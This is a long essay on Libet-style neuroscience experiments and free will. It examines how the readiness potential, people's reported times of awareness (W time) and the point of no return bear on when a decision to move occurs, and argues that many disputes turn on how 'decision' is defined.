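Some people think an early point of no return would threaten free will even if the decision itself came late. In a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), Mele sets out their argument:

1. In experiments like Libet's, the process leading to the movement passes the point of no return well before the person decides, somewhere between 550 ms and several seconds before muscle activity.
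2. So this is probably true of all decisions to act.
3. If the process has passed the point of no return well before the person decides, the decision is not free.
4. So probably no decisions to act are free.

Mele attacks the first step and leaves aside the third, which some philosophers reject because they think free will is possible even if earlier events determine everything people do. Libet's data can't show whether the first step is true, because every recording ended in a movement. Mele had proposed a stop-signal experiment to test this, and he considers the pedal experiment a more elegant version of it. If people can cancel a movement until about 200 ms before it would begin, the first step is false.

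He also cites Trevena and Miller's experiment to argue that decisions come later than Libet thought. Participants waited for a tone before deciding whether to tap a key. When they tapped, the muscle became active about 150 ms after the tone. If they decided after hearing it, less than 150 ms passed between the decision and muscle activity, far short of Libet's 550 ms. However, 150 ms is very little time to hear a tone, decide whether to move and start moving, so some participants may have decided beforehand, despite being told not to.

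Together, Mele's two points seem to create a problem for him. If people pass the point of no return 200 ms before muscle activity and decide less than 150 ms before it, they decide only after it is too late to stop. The gap would be much smaller than in the argument he rejects, but the order would be the same. By contrast, Schurger and colleagues define the point of no return as coming after the decision.

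The conflict disappears once we allow for the time it takes to react to the light. Suppose the circle turns red 150 ms before muscle activity, and the person decides to move 100 ms before it. Their brain is still processing the light when they decide, so they move. The light came on before the movement was settled, but too late to affect it. This supports Mele's reply to the argument against free will, but it is a problem for the point-of-no-return definition, which would date this decision 100 ms before the person made it.

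### Being unable to stop and being settled on acting

The definition also excludes decisions that people revoke, and a better stop signal would not change that. Suppose a woman on a high diving board decides to dive, bends her knees, then sees a swimmer below and steps back. She never reaches a point at which she can no longer stop, so under the definition she never decided to dive.

Now suppose she is still wondering whether to dive when she leans out too far and loses her balance. She can't stop herself from going into the water, but she has not decided to go in. The definition therefore counts this accident as a decision, and it also misses the decision she made in the earlier case.

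A defender could limit the definition to intentional movements, which would exclude the fall. The revoked dive is harder to explain away. The defender could say that the diver had only been inclined to dive, but that would mean nobody could change their mind about a decision, and it would rule out most distal decisions. Someone who decides in March to visit friends in July can cancel for months, and nobody would normally say that they decided only when the train left.

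The Berlin team did not use "decision" in this restricted sense either. Reimer (2022), in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, quotes their statement that "a decision to move can be cancelled" until 200 ms before movement. If deciding meant passing the point of no return, a decision could not be cancelled.

A person is settled on acting when they no longer treat the matter as open, whether or not they can still stop. The woman who stepped back was settled on diving while she could still stop, and the woman who fell was still undecided when she lost that ability. When someone decides to dive and does, they become both settled and unable to stop, but usually at different times.

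Participants in the pedal experiment had settled on a conditional plan. They had agreed to press when they felt like it unless the circle turned red. They were following that plan when they held back at a red circle, so they had not necessarily changed their minds. Similarly, a driver who plans to go straight on unless the lights change does not abandon the plan by stopping at a red light.

The point of no return can still set the latest possible time for a decision. If a movement results from a decision, the person must have decided before the movement became unstoppable. But the measured 200 ms includes the time people need to react to the light, so it is not that limit.

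### Libet's veto

Libet thought that people could still veto a movement after becoming aware of the urge to make it. He based this partly on urges that his students felt but did not act on. He also relied on the experiment in which people prepared to move at a set time and then cancelled the movement, but they were following instructions, so the experiment does not show that they could veto a spontaneous urge.

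Schurger and colleagues argue that the pedal experiment makes Libet's veto seem untenable, because people report becoming aware of the urge about 200 ms before moving, which is when the experiment estimates they can no longer stop. This objection assumes that the 200 ms applies to every way of stopping, but a person who vetoes their own urge does not have to wait for a light to reach the eye and for the brain to recognise it as red.

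If the command to move leaves the motor cortex 25 ms before muscle activity, someone who becomes aware of the urge 200 ms before muscle activity has 175 ms to block the movement. With Libet's corrected W time of about 150 ms, they have only about 125 ms. A veto is possible if people can block a movement that quickly after becoming aware of the urge. The pedal experiment did not measure how quickly people can do this, so it does not rule out a veto.

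Schurger and colleagues also cite studies in which an RP preceded the veto, which suggests that the veto starts unconsciously too. But on their own account, the RP before a movement can begin before the brain has decided to move, so an RP before a veto does not show that the brain had already decided to veto.

Libet denied that unconscious brain activity had to start the veto. According to Reimer, this turns the person into something like a driver inside their own body, able only to brake. Reimer finds traces of the same picture in the Berlin team's descriptions of people stopping their own movements, although the team insists that a veto is itself brain activity. In the race model, one set of brain signals blocks another, and Reimer argues that describing this as the person overriding their own brain is a mistake.

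A veto can be conscious even if earlier brain activity caused it. If a student notices an urge to move, changes her mind and keeps still, her awareness of the urge may have helped her stop, even if earlier brain activity produced both the awareness and the change of mind. To test whether awareness helps in this way, researchers would need to know when she became aware of the urge to within a few hundredths of a second.

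## The person's report as the decision

Only the student can say when she became aware of an urge, so researchers have to ask her. They can treat her answer as evidence of when she decided, in which case she may be wrong, just as a witness may be wrong about when a crash happened. Or they can adopt the report definition, under which the time a person reports is the time of the decision, so her answer can't be wrong.

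Some statements are themselves decisions. A chess player who says "I resign" resigns at that moment, and no recording of her brain could show that she had resigned ten seconds earlier. But Libet's students were recalling an event rather than announcing a decision. They reported when it had happened a few seconds after they moved, and people can misremember such things.

A more plausible rule, the awareness definition, places the decision when the person becomes aware of deciding, and treats the report as evidence of that awareness. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, note that some researchers treat intentions as conscious by definition. If decisions are also conscious by definition, the brain can't decide before the person is aware of it, whatever the electrodes record. But this would refute Libet's claim only by changing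 the meaning of "decision". Libet could still say that an unconscious brain process had already settled when the student would move.

Triggiani and colleagues separate four times that are easy to confuse, and give Libet's estimate of each:

| Event | Libet's estimate, relative to the movement |
|---|---|
| The intention begins in the brain | 550 ms before |
| The student becomes aware of it | 150 ms before |
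| The time the student gives for becoming aware of it | 200 ms before |
| The student gives the answer | A few seconds after |

Only the 200 ms figure came directly from the students. Libet estimated the time of awareness by correcting this figure for the errors they made in timing a skin pulse. He inferred the start of the intention from the readiness potential (RP).

### What people are asked to report

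Libet's students could report a want, an urge, an intention or a decision, which on Mele's account can occur at different times. Braun, Wessler and Friese pooled almost 40 studies in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (2021) and checked whether the wording mattered. In studies whose instructions used "urge" instead of "intention", the interval between W time and the reported time of movement was 28 ms longer, as we would expect if urges come before intentions. But the studies differed in other ways too, and 28 ms is a small part of the gap between RP onset and W time.

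Changing the task can have a larger effect. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Walsh and colleagues had 14 people press a key. In some blocks they always pressed, and in others they could choose to cancel at the last moment. Average W time was 283 ms before the press when they always pressed, and 408 ms when they could cancel. People may have made the decision earlier when they could cancel, or they may just have been watching themselves more closely.

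In 2014, Vinding and colleagues asked 22 people either to act on an intention immediately or to form one and wait a full turn of the clock, 2.55 seconds, before acting. On average, participants reported the intention 58 ms before the key press in the immediate condition and 2,558 ms before it in the delayed condition. So people can report a distal intention as well as a proximal one, depending on the instructions. But the second figure is almost exactly the instructed delay, so participants could have produced it by noting the clock hand's position when they pressed the key and reporting the same position for the intention.

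The pooled estimates from Braun and colleagues, as Triggiani and colleagues report them, are:

| Interval | Published studies | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the brain activity to W time | 6 | 479 ms |
| From the start of the brain activity to the movement | 6 | 698 ms |
| From W time to the movement | 33 | 122 ms |
| From W time to the reported time of the movement | 23 | 134 ms |
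| From the movement to its reported time | 33 | 13 ms |

The rows do not add up exactly because they pool different sets of results. They confirm that RP onset usually comes before W time, but this evidence comes from only six studies. W time also varied widely between the experiments that Triggiani and colleagues review, where averages for groups of healthy people making simple hand movements ranged from about 400 ms before the movement to about 20 ms after it. Some of that spread arises because some researchers counted back from the muscle activity and others from the button press.

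### Changing the report after the movement

If a W report simply recorded an experience that came before the movement, nothing after the movement should affect it. Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007), in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse from a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the brain beneath it. Participants pressed a button whenever they liked and used a clock to report either when they had intended to press it or when they had pressed it. In half of the trials they received a pulse over the pre-supplementary motor area, either as the movement began or 200 ms later. In the other half the coil pointed away from the head.

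According to Triggiani and colleagues, the immediate pulse moved the reported time of the intention 9 ms earlier, and the later pulse moved it 16 ms earlier. The pulses also moved the reported time of the movement by 14 and 9 ms, which Lau and colleagues describe as a shift forward in time. A pulse half a second or more after the movement had no such effect, and neither did a pulse over the primary motor cortex. Lau and colleagues concluded that the perceived start of an intention depends partly on brain activity after the movement. They suggest that the brain estimates this time by combining several noisy signals.

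In *We infer rather than perceive the moment we decided to act* (Banks and Isham, 2009), participants pressed a button that gave no sensation of a click, and a beep marked the press 5 to 60 ms late. The longer the delay, the later people said they had decided, and their reported times almost always fell after the muscles had become active. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on a video delayed by 120 ms, and their reported decision time (W time) moved 44 ms later.

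These results refute the report definition. The participants had already pressed the button when the beep sounded, so a later beep could not have postponed the decision that led to the press. The same problem arises in a 2016 experiment that Triggiani and colleagues cite, in which Lush and colleagues found that people who were highly responsive to hypnosis gave an average W time about 20 ms after the movement. If their reports determined when the decision occurred, these people typically decided to move after they had already moved.

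As evidence, the reports can survive some distortion. In the video experiment, W time moved by 44/120, or about 37 per cent, of the delay. Suppose that a W report is a weighted average in which the perceived time of the movement counts for 37 per cent and the actual time of awareness for 63 per cent. Libet's students placed their awareness at 204 ms and their movement at 86 ms before muscle activity. The awareness would then have come at

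(204 − 0.37 × 86)/0.63 ≈ 273 ms

before muscle activity. On these assumptions, awareness came about 70 ms earlier than the students said, and still more than a quarter of a second after RP onset in the spontaneous series. The calculation is only a rough guide, because people could feel their own hand and may not have perceived the movement as a full 120 ms late. If they perceived a smaller delay, the weight on the movement is larger, and awareness came earlier still.

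Brain stimulation also provides evidence that people do not work out W time solely from the movement. In 2015 Douglas and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the scalp over either the primary motor cortex or the angular gyrus, an area towards the back of the brain. This moved W time 60 to 70 ms earlier without changing the reported time of the movement. If people had only counted back a fixed amount from when they thought they moved, the two reports should have shifted together.

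Reports also depend on what people attend to. In 2007 Haggard and Cole had participants press a key that produced a tone, and in some blocks told them only afterwards whether to report the time of the intention, the key press or the tone. In those blocks, participants placed all three at about the same time. People who did not know in advance that they would have to date their intention seem to have kept little usable record of when it occurred.

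*Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* found in four experiments that W time changes with the speed of the clock's hand and the number of markings on the dial. A clock position is also ambiguous, because the hand returns to it every 2.56 seconds. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* therefore counted positions up to 40 degrees (about 0.28 seconds) past the hand's position at the button press as reports of an intention after the press, and positions further round as reports from the previous turn.

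Libet's correction for clock errors is no more stable. Dominik and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 without training people on the skin pulse. On average, their participants reported the pulse 193 ms later than Libet's students had, or roughly 145 ms after it was delivered. Their W time was 105 ms later than Libet's, or about 100 ms before the movement. The correction moves Libet's W time about 50 ms closer to the movement, but it would move Dominik's further away, from about 100 ms to about 245 ms before it.

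*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* describes three possibilities: W reports may be merely imprecise, they may be inferences about an experience, or people may have no access to their intentions and unknowingly make up the times afterwards. The shifts of 9 to 70 ms fit the second best. People seem to use later information to judge when an experience occurred, but an effect of that size does not show that there was no experience.

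On some trials, there may have been no conscious intention to report. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, whose 2019 study supplied one of the estimates of the point of no return, asked 16 people after each spontaneous button press how they had experienced the intention. The participants described it as "vivid and conscious" after 45 per cent of presses and as a vague feeling of wanting after 34 per cent. After the other 21 per cent, they said they had pressed the button without thinking about it. In Libet's W series, students had to give a time after every movement. If their experiences were similar, about a fifth of the times they gave were for movements with no remembered intention.

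### Asking before the movement

In *The timing of the conscious intention to move*, Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008) did not rely on the clock or on participants' memory. Participants chose when to move and moved as soon as they thought of it, while tones sounded at unpredictable moments. If a tone came when they already intended to move, they had to cancel the movement; otherwise, they ignored the tone.

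The method relies on finding which tones are missing from a tally of tones followed by a movement. Suppose the schedule would put 20 tones in each tenth of a second before the movements. People ignore the tones that come 2.5 seconds ahead, so all 20 are counted. When a tone comes 1 second ahead, they already intend to move, so they cancel the movement and the tone isn't counted. Tones in the last tenth of a second are counted because they come too late for anyone to stop. The tally therefore has a gap, and its earliest edge marks when people start to be aware of an intention.

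Matsuhashi and Hallett put this edge an average of 1.42 seconds before the movement. The RP began 2.17 seconds before the movement, so brain activity still came first. But by this measure, people knew about the coming movement more than a second earlier than they do in a typical clock experiment.

Verbaarschot and colleagues found a similar gap, from 1.4 to 0.65 seconds before the press. To check whether the tones were interfering, they included one condition with tones that people could ignore completely and two with no tones. People pressed about 0.3 seconds sooner in the conditions with tones, but the tones did not seem to hurry the brain's preparation. The tones also did not usually create an intention, since participants ignored 78 per cent of them.

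The questionnaires are less reassuring. Nine of the 12 people whose answers the researchers analysed found it at least sometimes difficult to judge whether they had been intending to press when the tone sounded. Two had cancelled whenever they expected a tone, so the researchers excluded the rest of their data.

In *Latent awareness*, Parés-Pujolràs, Kim and colleagues (2019) combined an interruption with a report. Participants watched a stream of black letters and pressed a key whenever they wanted. When an orange letter occasionally appeared, they were to press only if they were already preparing to. On some trials, they also named the letter they had seen when they first felt the urge to press. They placed the urge about 400 ms before their spontaneous presses and about 500 ms before presses in response to an orange letter.

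An RP built up before the orange letters that people responded to, but not before the ones they ignored. This suggested that RP onset marks the start of a latent awareness, which people can report if asked but would not otherwise notice. If so, people's own reports could give the early-decision account some support.

Gavenas and colleagues identified a flaw in this design. Some orange letters must have appeared when the person was about to press and could no longer stop. An RP would precede those presses regardless of what the person was aware of. In their own tone experiment, a press within 200 ms of the tone showed that the person had been unable to hold still, which happened on 24 per cent of the trials with tones. When they excluded those trials, the voltage before the tone was the same for "yes" and "no" answers about preparing to move, with a Bayes factor of 0.09, which is strong evidence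 of no difference. When they added the failed stops back to the "yes" answers, the slope reappeared.

Parés-Pujolràs and two colleagues found the same result in 2023. Participants answered with the hand they were not using for the spontaneous presses, and the difference in the RP disappeared. Given both groups' results, there is little reason to think the early RP reflects an awareness of preparing to move.

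Beta power may be a better guide to what people can report. In the recordings by Gavenas and colleagues, power in the slower part of the beta range was lower before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. However, the Bayes factor for this difference was an inconclusive 0.71. People may also have become aware of the state of their motor system only when asked.

In another study, Schneider and colleagues (2013) used a computer to predict a person's movements from their EEG in real time, and asked the person what they were thinking whenever it predicted one. About 30 per cent of the time, people were not thinking about moving. The computer's false alarm rate was about 15 per cent, so Triggiani and colleagues infer that in the other 15 per cent of cases the brain had formed an intention without the person's knowledge. This is possible, but a correct prediction shows only that a movement was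 likely, and a person can be likely to move before they or their brain has settled on it.

### Why the clock and the tones disagree

The pooled W time is 122 ms before the movement, while the estimate from the tones is 1,420 ms before it. Errors of the size that Lau's and Banks's groups produced are too small to explain this 1.3-second difference.

Matsuhashi and Hallett argue that the two methods pick up different stages of awareness. Someone absorbed in a book may not notice that they are hungry, but can say so at once if a friend asks. Similarly, a tone may prompt a person to notice an intention that they would otherwise notice only just before moving. Hallett later wrote that the time at which we can appreciate a coming movement may depend on "how we interrogate our brain". Verbaarschot and colleagues agree, and regard intending as a process with early stages that the tones can detect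 but the clock cannot.

Gavenas and colleagues doubt that the tones show intentions beginning so early. The method assumes that people can judge instantly whether they are preparing to move, and that judging does not disturb the preparation. If the judgement takes 300 ms, an intention that begins 1.1 seconds before the movement will appear to begin at 1.4 seconds, because people can hear the tone before the intention forms and answer afterwards. This would explain part of the difference but not most of it. Their more serious worry is that the tone may disrupt the preparation, in which case nobody can say when the cancelled movement would have occurred.

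Cancellation and clock reports may also measure different intentions. Participants knew that they would move within a few seconds on every trial, so some may have cancelled because they intended to move soon, whereas clock reports are meant to time the urge or intention to move now. The instructions in both cancellation experiments support this possibility, because people were supposed to move as soon as they thought of it or felt an intention. If they obeyed, an intention to move now could not have lasted for 1.4 seconds before they moved. Either they did not obey, or they detected at the tone something less than an intention to move now.

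If the tones do detect an early stage of awareness, defining the decision by awareness requires specifying which stage counts. The decision would occur more than a second before the movement if the person only has to be able to answer "yes" when asked, but in the last fifth of a second if they have to notice it unprompted. A person can meet the first condition before the second in a single trial without changing their mind in between.

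### Checking reports against something else

To find out how accurate reports are, researchers need an independent time to compare them with. One candidate is the time of activity in the motor cortex. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* describes a paralysed patient who produced movements through an implant that read signals from this area. The patient's reported intention largely coincided with the response there. In 2022 Aflalo and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of other paralysed people and found no activity that specified W time. The implant sometimes produced the movement before the time at which the person reported deciding to move. Researchers can use these recordings to find which activity accompanies a report, but not to establish that the report was right, because they would first have to know which activity is the decision.

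Another approach is to compare reports with an accumulator model. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, asked five people to judge the direction of moving dots. The experimenters controlled how long the dots stayed on the screen, so people often made up their minds before they could answer. After answering, participants set a clock to the moment they felt they had decided.

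People reported earlier decisions when the motion was stronger, as an accumulator model predicts. Kang and colleagues then fitted the model to the reported times alone, without using data on whether the answers were correct. The fitted model predicted how accurate four of the five people had been at each strength of motion. This is an impressive test because the times would have contained no information about accuracy if people had made them up or had always chosen a point shortly before they answered.

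But the test cannot detect a constant error. The model adds a fixed non-decision time to the time taken to reach the threshold. If someone always reported deciding 200 ms too late, the fitted non-decision time would be 200 ms longer and the predicted accuracy would not change. So the reports can track the relative timing of decisions and still be consistently late. Kang's participants also had evidence to weigh, so they had a clearer event to notice than someone waiting for an urge.

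For self-initiated movements, Schurger's 2018 model has a second threshold slightly below the one that triggers the movement. As Triggiani and colleagues explain, crossing the lower threshold produces a signal that a movement is probably about to happen, and this signal contributes to W time. After a long wait, the activity tends to climb slowly, so it takes longer to get from the lower threshold to the upper one. The model therefore predicted earlier W times after longer waits, and Schurger's data strongly supported this prediction.

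On this model, the threshold crossing that Schurger and colleagues call the decision may come after people become aware that they are about to move. W time would then be close to the decision but would not be a report of it. Similarly, someone about to sneeze knows that a sneeze is coming slightly before it becomes unstoppable.

### Whether an experience has an exact time

All these attempts to correct W time assume there is a true time of awareness for the report to match. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne denied this in *Time and the Observer* (1992). Different parts of the brain process different information at different times, and Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that there is no place where it all comes together and becomes conscious. At a scale of a few hundred milliseconds, there may therefore be no fact about exactly when an experience occurred.

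In one illusion they discuss, a red spot flashes on a screen, followed a fraction of a second later by a green spot nearby. People see a single spot that moves across and turns green on the way. The brain had no information about the green spot until the second flash, so it must have used later information to fill in what people see between the flashes.

Perhaps the brain delayed the whole experience until it had processed both flashes. Or perhaps people first experienced two separate spots, and the brain then replaced the memory. People would sincerely report the same thing either way, and Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that no further fact makes one account true and the other false.

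Banks and Isham's late beep may likewise have changed either when people experienced the decision or only how they remembered it. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, there is no fact about which of the two happened.

Dennett and Kinsbourne compared consciousness to the British Empire learning of the truce that ended the War of 1812. Diplomats signed it in Belgium in December 1814, but the news took weeks to spread, and troops fought at New Orleans in the meantime. Each official heard on a particular day, but there was no exact day on which the Empire as a whole found out.

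Critics reply that even if nobody can tell the two accounts of the illusion apart, Dennett and Kinsbourne are too quick to conclude that there is no real difference between them. The accounts describe different sequences of events in the brain. If researchers found out which kind of activity makes an experience conscious, they could check whether that activity occurred once or twice. Researchers have not agreed on which kind it is, so this reply leaves the question open.

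Their argument could also make the time of awareness indefinite only within limits. The Empire didn't find out on any exact day, but it certainly found out after the signing and before the end of 1815. Suppose that awareness of an urge is spread over 200 ms, centred on Libet's corrected W time of 150 ms before muscle activity. It would then run from 250 to 50 ms before muscle activity, still clearly later than an RP onset at 535 ms. But there would be no fact about whether it came before or after a point of no return at 200 ms.

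## Which disagreements are about words and which are about the brain

Even if awareness of an urge is spread over 200 ms, the averaged readiness potential (RP) still begins before that awareness. But to conclude that the student's brain decided before she did, we would also need a time for the decision, which neither the electrodes nor the clock can measure.

### Libet's argument in steps

The argument for an unconscious decision runs like this:

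1. The student decided to flex at time D.
2. She became aware of deciding at time W.
3. D came before W.
4. People make a decision consciously only if they are aware of making it at the time.
5. So the student did not make the decision consciously.

If steps 1 to 4 are true, the conclusion follows. Accepting step 2 is already generous, because Libet's students mostly reported "wanting" or an "urge". D depends entirely on how we define a decision.

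The table gives times in milliseconds relative to the start of muscle activity, so negative times come before it. If D − W is negative, the decision came before awareness and step 3 is true. The last two columns use the W time the students reported (−200) and the W time after Libet's correction for errors with the clock (−150).

| Definition of the decision | D | D − W, reported W | D − W, corrected W |
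|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of the RP, spontaneous series | −535 | −335 | −385 |
| Movement becomes predictable, slideshow experiment (t-test) | about −50 | +150 | +100 |
| Threshold crossing, accumulator model | about −100 | +100 | +50 |
| Evidence stops counting | none, because the task supplies no evidence | – | – |
| Point of no return, pedal experiment | about −200 | 0 | −50 |
| Person becomes aware of deciding | same as W | 0 | 0 |

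The values for predictability and threshold crossing rest on the assumption that the muscle becomes active 50 ms before the button press. All the rows use the same voltages and clock readings, yet step 3 is true in the first row and false in others.

Only the first row gives a difference much larger than the likely errors. The times come from different experiments, and W time varies between them. In the experiment Schurger used to fit his model, W time and the assumed threshold crossing both fell about 150 ms before the press, which would make the difference zero instead of +100 ms. The difference in the predictability row could change sign with a better classifier, such as the one Fried and colleagues trained on recordings from inside the brain.

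A positive difference does not show that the student decided consciously. If she reported awareness at −200 ms and crossed the threshold at −100 ms, she can't have been noticing a decision she had already made. She may have noticed an urge, or a decision that was about to happen. The late-decision account therefore counters Libet's argument without proving that the decision was conscious.

In 2001 Haggard and Libet stated the argument without mentioning a decision. They wrote that if conscious intention came before RP onset, the idea of conscious free will would be tenable. If it came afterwards, conscious free will could not exist, because the intention would be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause. But an intention could be a consequence of earlier brain activity and still cause the movement, just as a fire alarm set off by smoke still makes people leave the building.

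Libet (1999) explained that he compared awareness with RP onset because, on the traditional view, conscious will should appear at or before the onset and command the brain to act. He added that conscious will appearing 550 ms or more before the act "seemed intuitively unlikely". So he expected, from intuition, that the traditional view would fail his test before he had any W times. But someone who holds that view can reject the test by saying that conscious will triggers the movement and that the early part of the RP comes before the trigger.

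### How a criterion turns into a finding

Researchers need some rule for timing a decision, and choosing one does no harm if they restate it in the conclusion. The typical mistake is to choose a rule in the methods and then report it as a discovery.

In the discussion section of their 1983 paper, Libet and colleagues recall that in 1982 they had "postulated" that the main rise of a type II readiness potential (RP) reflects the process that initiates a voluntary act. On the next page, they reply to the threshold proposal by defending a claim about initiation, that something must start the process at RP onset. Three pages later, they write that the brain evidently "decides" to initiate the act before the person is aware of it. They present no new recordings in between that could turn the postulate into a result.

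Libet's group examined the validity of W reports more closely than that of the RP. They spent several pages on W reports and, besides using the skin pulse as a check, had students report W time by two methods. In one, students named the spot's position on the dial. In the other, the spot stopped at a random position after the movement, and students said whether they had become aware before or after it reached that position. Both methods gave similar W times. For the RP, they cited earlier work establishing its validity "as an indicator of cerebral activity". The RP does indicate cerebral activity, but it may still be a poor indicator of a decision.

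Supporters of a late decision can make a similar mistake. Schurger and colleagues say that awareness coincides with the decision *if* threshold crossing marks the decision. But they also count W reports as evidence that something decisive happens in the last 200 ms, and then say that these reports are reasonably accurate if the decision is late. If we use the reports to help date the decision, their agreement with that date cannot confirm that they are accurate.

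Readers can catch the mistake by replacing "decision" in the conclusion with the rule the methods section uses to identify one. "The brain decides before the person is aware of deciding" becomes "brain activity leaves its baseline before the person is aware of wanting to move". The second claim is well supported but much less surprising, because every voluntary movement needs some brain activity beforehand.

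### Banning the word

This replacement is close to a general method for finding verbal disputes, which are disagreements that disappear once the parties stop using a word in different senses. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* introduces the idea with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

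Chalmers proposes banning the disputed word and checking whether the parties still disagree about some sentence that doesn't use it. Settling that disagreement must also at least partly settle the original one. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was verbal. The test can fail when a word is so basic that the language has no other way to state the issue, which may be true of "good". "Decision" is unlikely to be such a word, because each definition in the table can be stated without it.

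When the question has the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests using a separate term for each meaning of X. Here, an *O-decision* is the moment when movement-related activity begins, and a *T-decision* is the moment when it crosses the threshold. Suppose one researcher says that the student decided at −535 ms and another says −100 ms. If they agree on when the O-decision and the T-decision occurred, their dispute is verbal, like the one about the squirrel. The dispute between Bogler's and Schurger's groups, who date the decision in a ballistic trial 4.5 seconds apart, is also verbal.

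Chalmers points out that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair of people and factual for another. Libet's disagreement with Schurger is partly factual, because they would still disagree about whether anything distinctive starts at RP onset on each trial even if they had no word for deciding.

Several questions about self-initiated movements survive the ban:

| Question without the word "decision" | Where the evidence stands |
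|---|---|
| Does a distinct process begin on each trial when the averaged RP begins? | Unresolved, because EEG is too noisy to show single RPs clearly |
| Does similar activity occur when no movement follows? | Yes in some tasks, but how often it occurs during free waiting is unknown |
| Does the early activity settle when the person will move? | In the slideshow experiment, EEG predicted the press only in about the last 0.1 seconds, but recordings from single cells might do better |
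| Can later input still change the outcome? | A red light can stop the movement, but whether a reason to move at another time would still count is unclear |
| How late can the person stop? | Until about 200 ms before muscle activity if a red light prompts them, and possibly later if they stop of their own accord |
| Does awareness of the urge affect what happens next? | Unknown, because W time does not show what would have happened without the awareness |

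If two researchers agreed on every answer and one still asked which event was *really* the decision, Chalmers would reply that the question was now about how people use a word. Researchers can investigate that with surveys, as Nolte and colleagues did for "deciding" and "intending", but the two would learn nothing more about the student's brain from the results.

Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter. Whether an act counts as "murder" can affect a person's life, and calling something "torture" changes how people respond to it. The word "decide" matters in this way too. People who hear that their brain had *decided* before they knew may feel that they had no control, whereas few would worry if they heard that their brain had begun to prepare. Schurger, Roskies and Maoz say in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* that they regularly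 receive emails, often desperate, about studies that seem to threaten free will.

### One concept for each measurement

Percy Bridgman would probably have liked the idea of splitting the word "decision" into separate terms. He studied matter at pressures so high that existing gauges stopped working, and each time he broke his own record he needed a new way to measure pressure. So he had practical reasons to ask whether two instruments measured the same quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded length measured with a ruler and length measured with light as different concepts. Even when the results agreed, scientists had to show that the two methods measured the same thing.

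His caution is useful here, because nobody has shown that RP onset and threshold crossing are two measurements of a single event. But applying his rule strictly would give us too many concepts. Each of the three statistical methods in the slideshow experiment would define its own kind of onset, and so its own kind of decision, and changing the baseline would add more. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would multiply concepts endlessly and make it harder to give a simple, unified account of nature.

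Researchers who debate the best way to find an onset are assuming that a method can get it wrong. A method for timing decisions can also be wrong. A decision normally ends deliberation and leads to action, and the person can usually say what they decided and sometimes reverse it. A rule for finding a point on an averaged curve includes none of these features, so it cannot be the whole meaning of "decision".

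Libet's use of RP onset to mark when a decision occurs would still be reasonable as a provisional definition, like Tolman's definition of hunger as time since feeding. Researchers would then need a way to test whether Libet's definition was a good one.

### Testing a measure without an agreed standard

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. They could check a test for choosing employees against how well those employees later worked, but they had no similar standard for anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to proceed when no single criterion adequately defines the quality a test is meant to measure. Researchers work out what else should be true if the test measures that quality, then check whether it is true.

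In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, scores correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but have almost no relation to career aims or social class. The two new correlations support the anxiety interpretation, and the lack of a relation counts against ambition, but no single result defines anxiety.

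We can test RP onset the same way. If it marks the decision to move, similar activity should not appear when people decide against moving, but Gomes noted that it does. If it marks decisions in general, it should appear before choices that matter, but the RP was weak or absent when people chose which cause should get a donation. If it shows that the brain has already settled on moving now, the early activity should predict the movement, but it did not in the slideshow experiment. Each failure could have another explanation, such as a cancelled decision, a signal masked by other activity, or a small sample, but together the failures make RP onset a poor measure of deciding.

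Cronbach and Meehl add that when two measures fail to agree as expected, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in one of the measures or in the idea of what they measure. Libet took the gap between RP onset and W time to mean that the brain makes a decision before the person notices it. But people may be reporting the times of their decisions fairly accurately, in which case RP onset is the faulty measure. Or deciding may be an extended process with no single time to measure.

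Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that "without valid measures even replicable results are uninformative". That is too strong for the RP, from which researchers do learn something about the brain before movement. But the warning applies to the claim about decisions. Laboratories have found the averaged RP repeatedly, so the curve is reliable, but this doesn't show that its onset is a decision.

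A new measure can replace the standard people first used to judge it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is temperature. People originally judged heat by touch, and the readings of mercury thermometers roughly matched their judgments. But observers agreed with each other more when they used a thermometer, and the readings were more regular. For instance, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained why mercury expands when heated in terms of particles too small to see. People now trust a thermometer over touch when the two differ.

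We could eventually use a brain measurement to correct people's reports of their decisions in the same way. The measurement would first have to agree roughly with clear everyday cases, and then reveal regularities that the reports missed. The commitment time that Luo and colleagues inferred in rats is some progress towards this, because it marked when clicks stopped affecting the choice. RP onset has not met the first requirement.

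### The charge of conceptual confusion

The neurologist Parashkev Nachev and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a more radical criticism in *The neural antecedents to voluntary action* (2014). They argued that many influential hypotheses in this field are incoherent, so no experiment could support them.

Nachev and Hacker reject the idea that decisions and intentions have exact times. Lunch may be at one o'clock, they say, but not at one o'clock, 10 seconds and 25 milliseconds. In the same way, "When did you decide?" often has an answer, but never one in milliseconds. They add that people do not feel an intention begin, as they might feel nausea come on, and that an intention can last through a night's sleep. They also argue that "a meaningless question can have a consistent answer", so the fairly consistent W times that Libet's students gave do not show that intentions have exact times.

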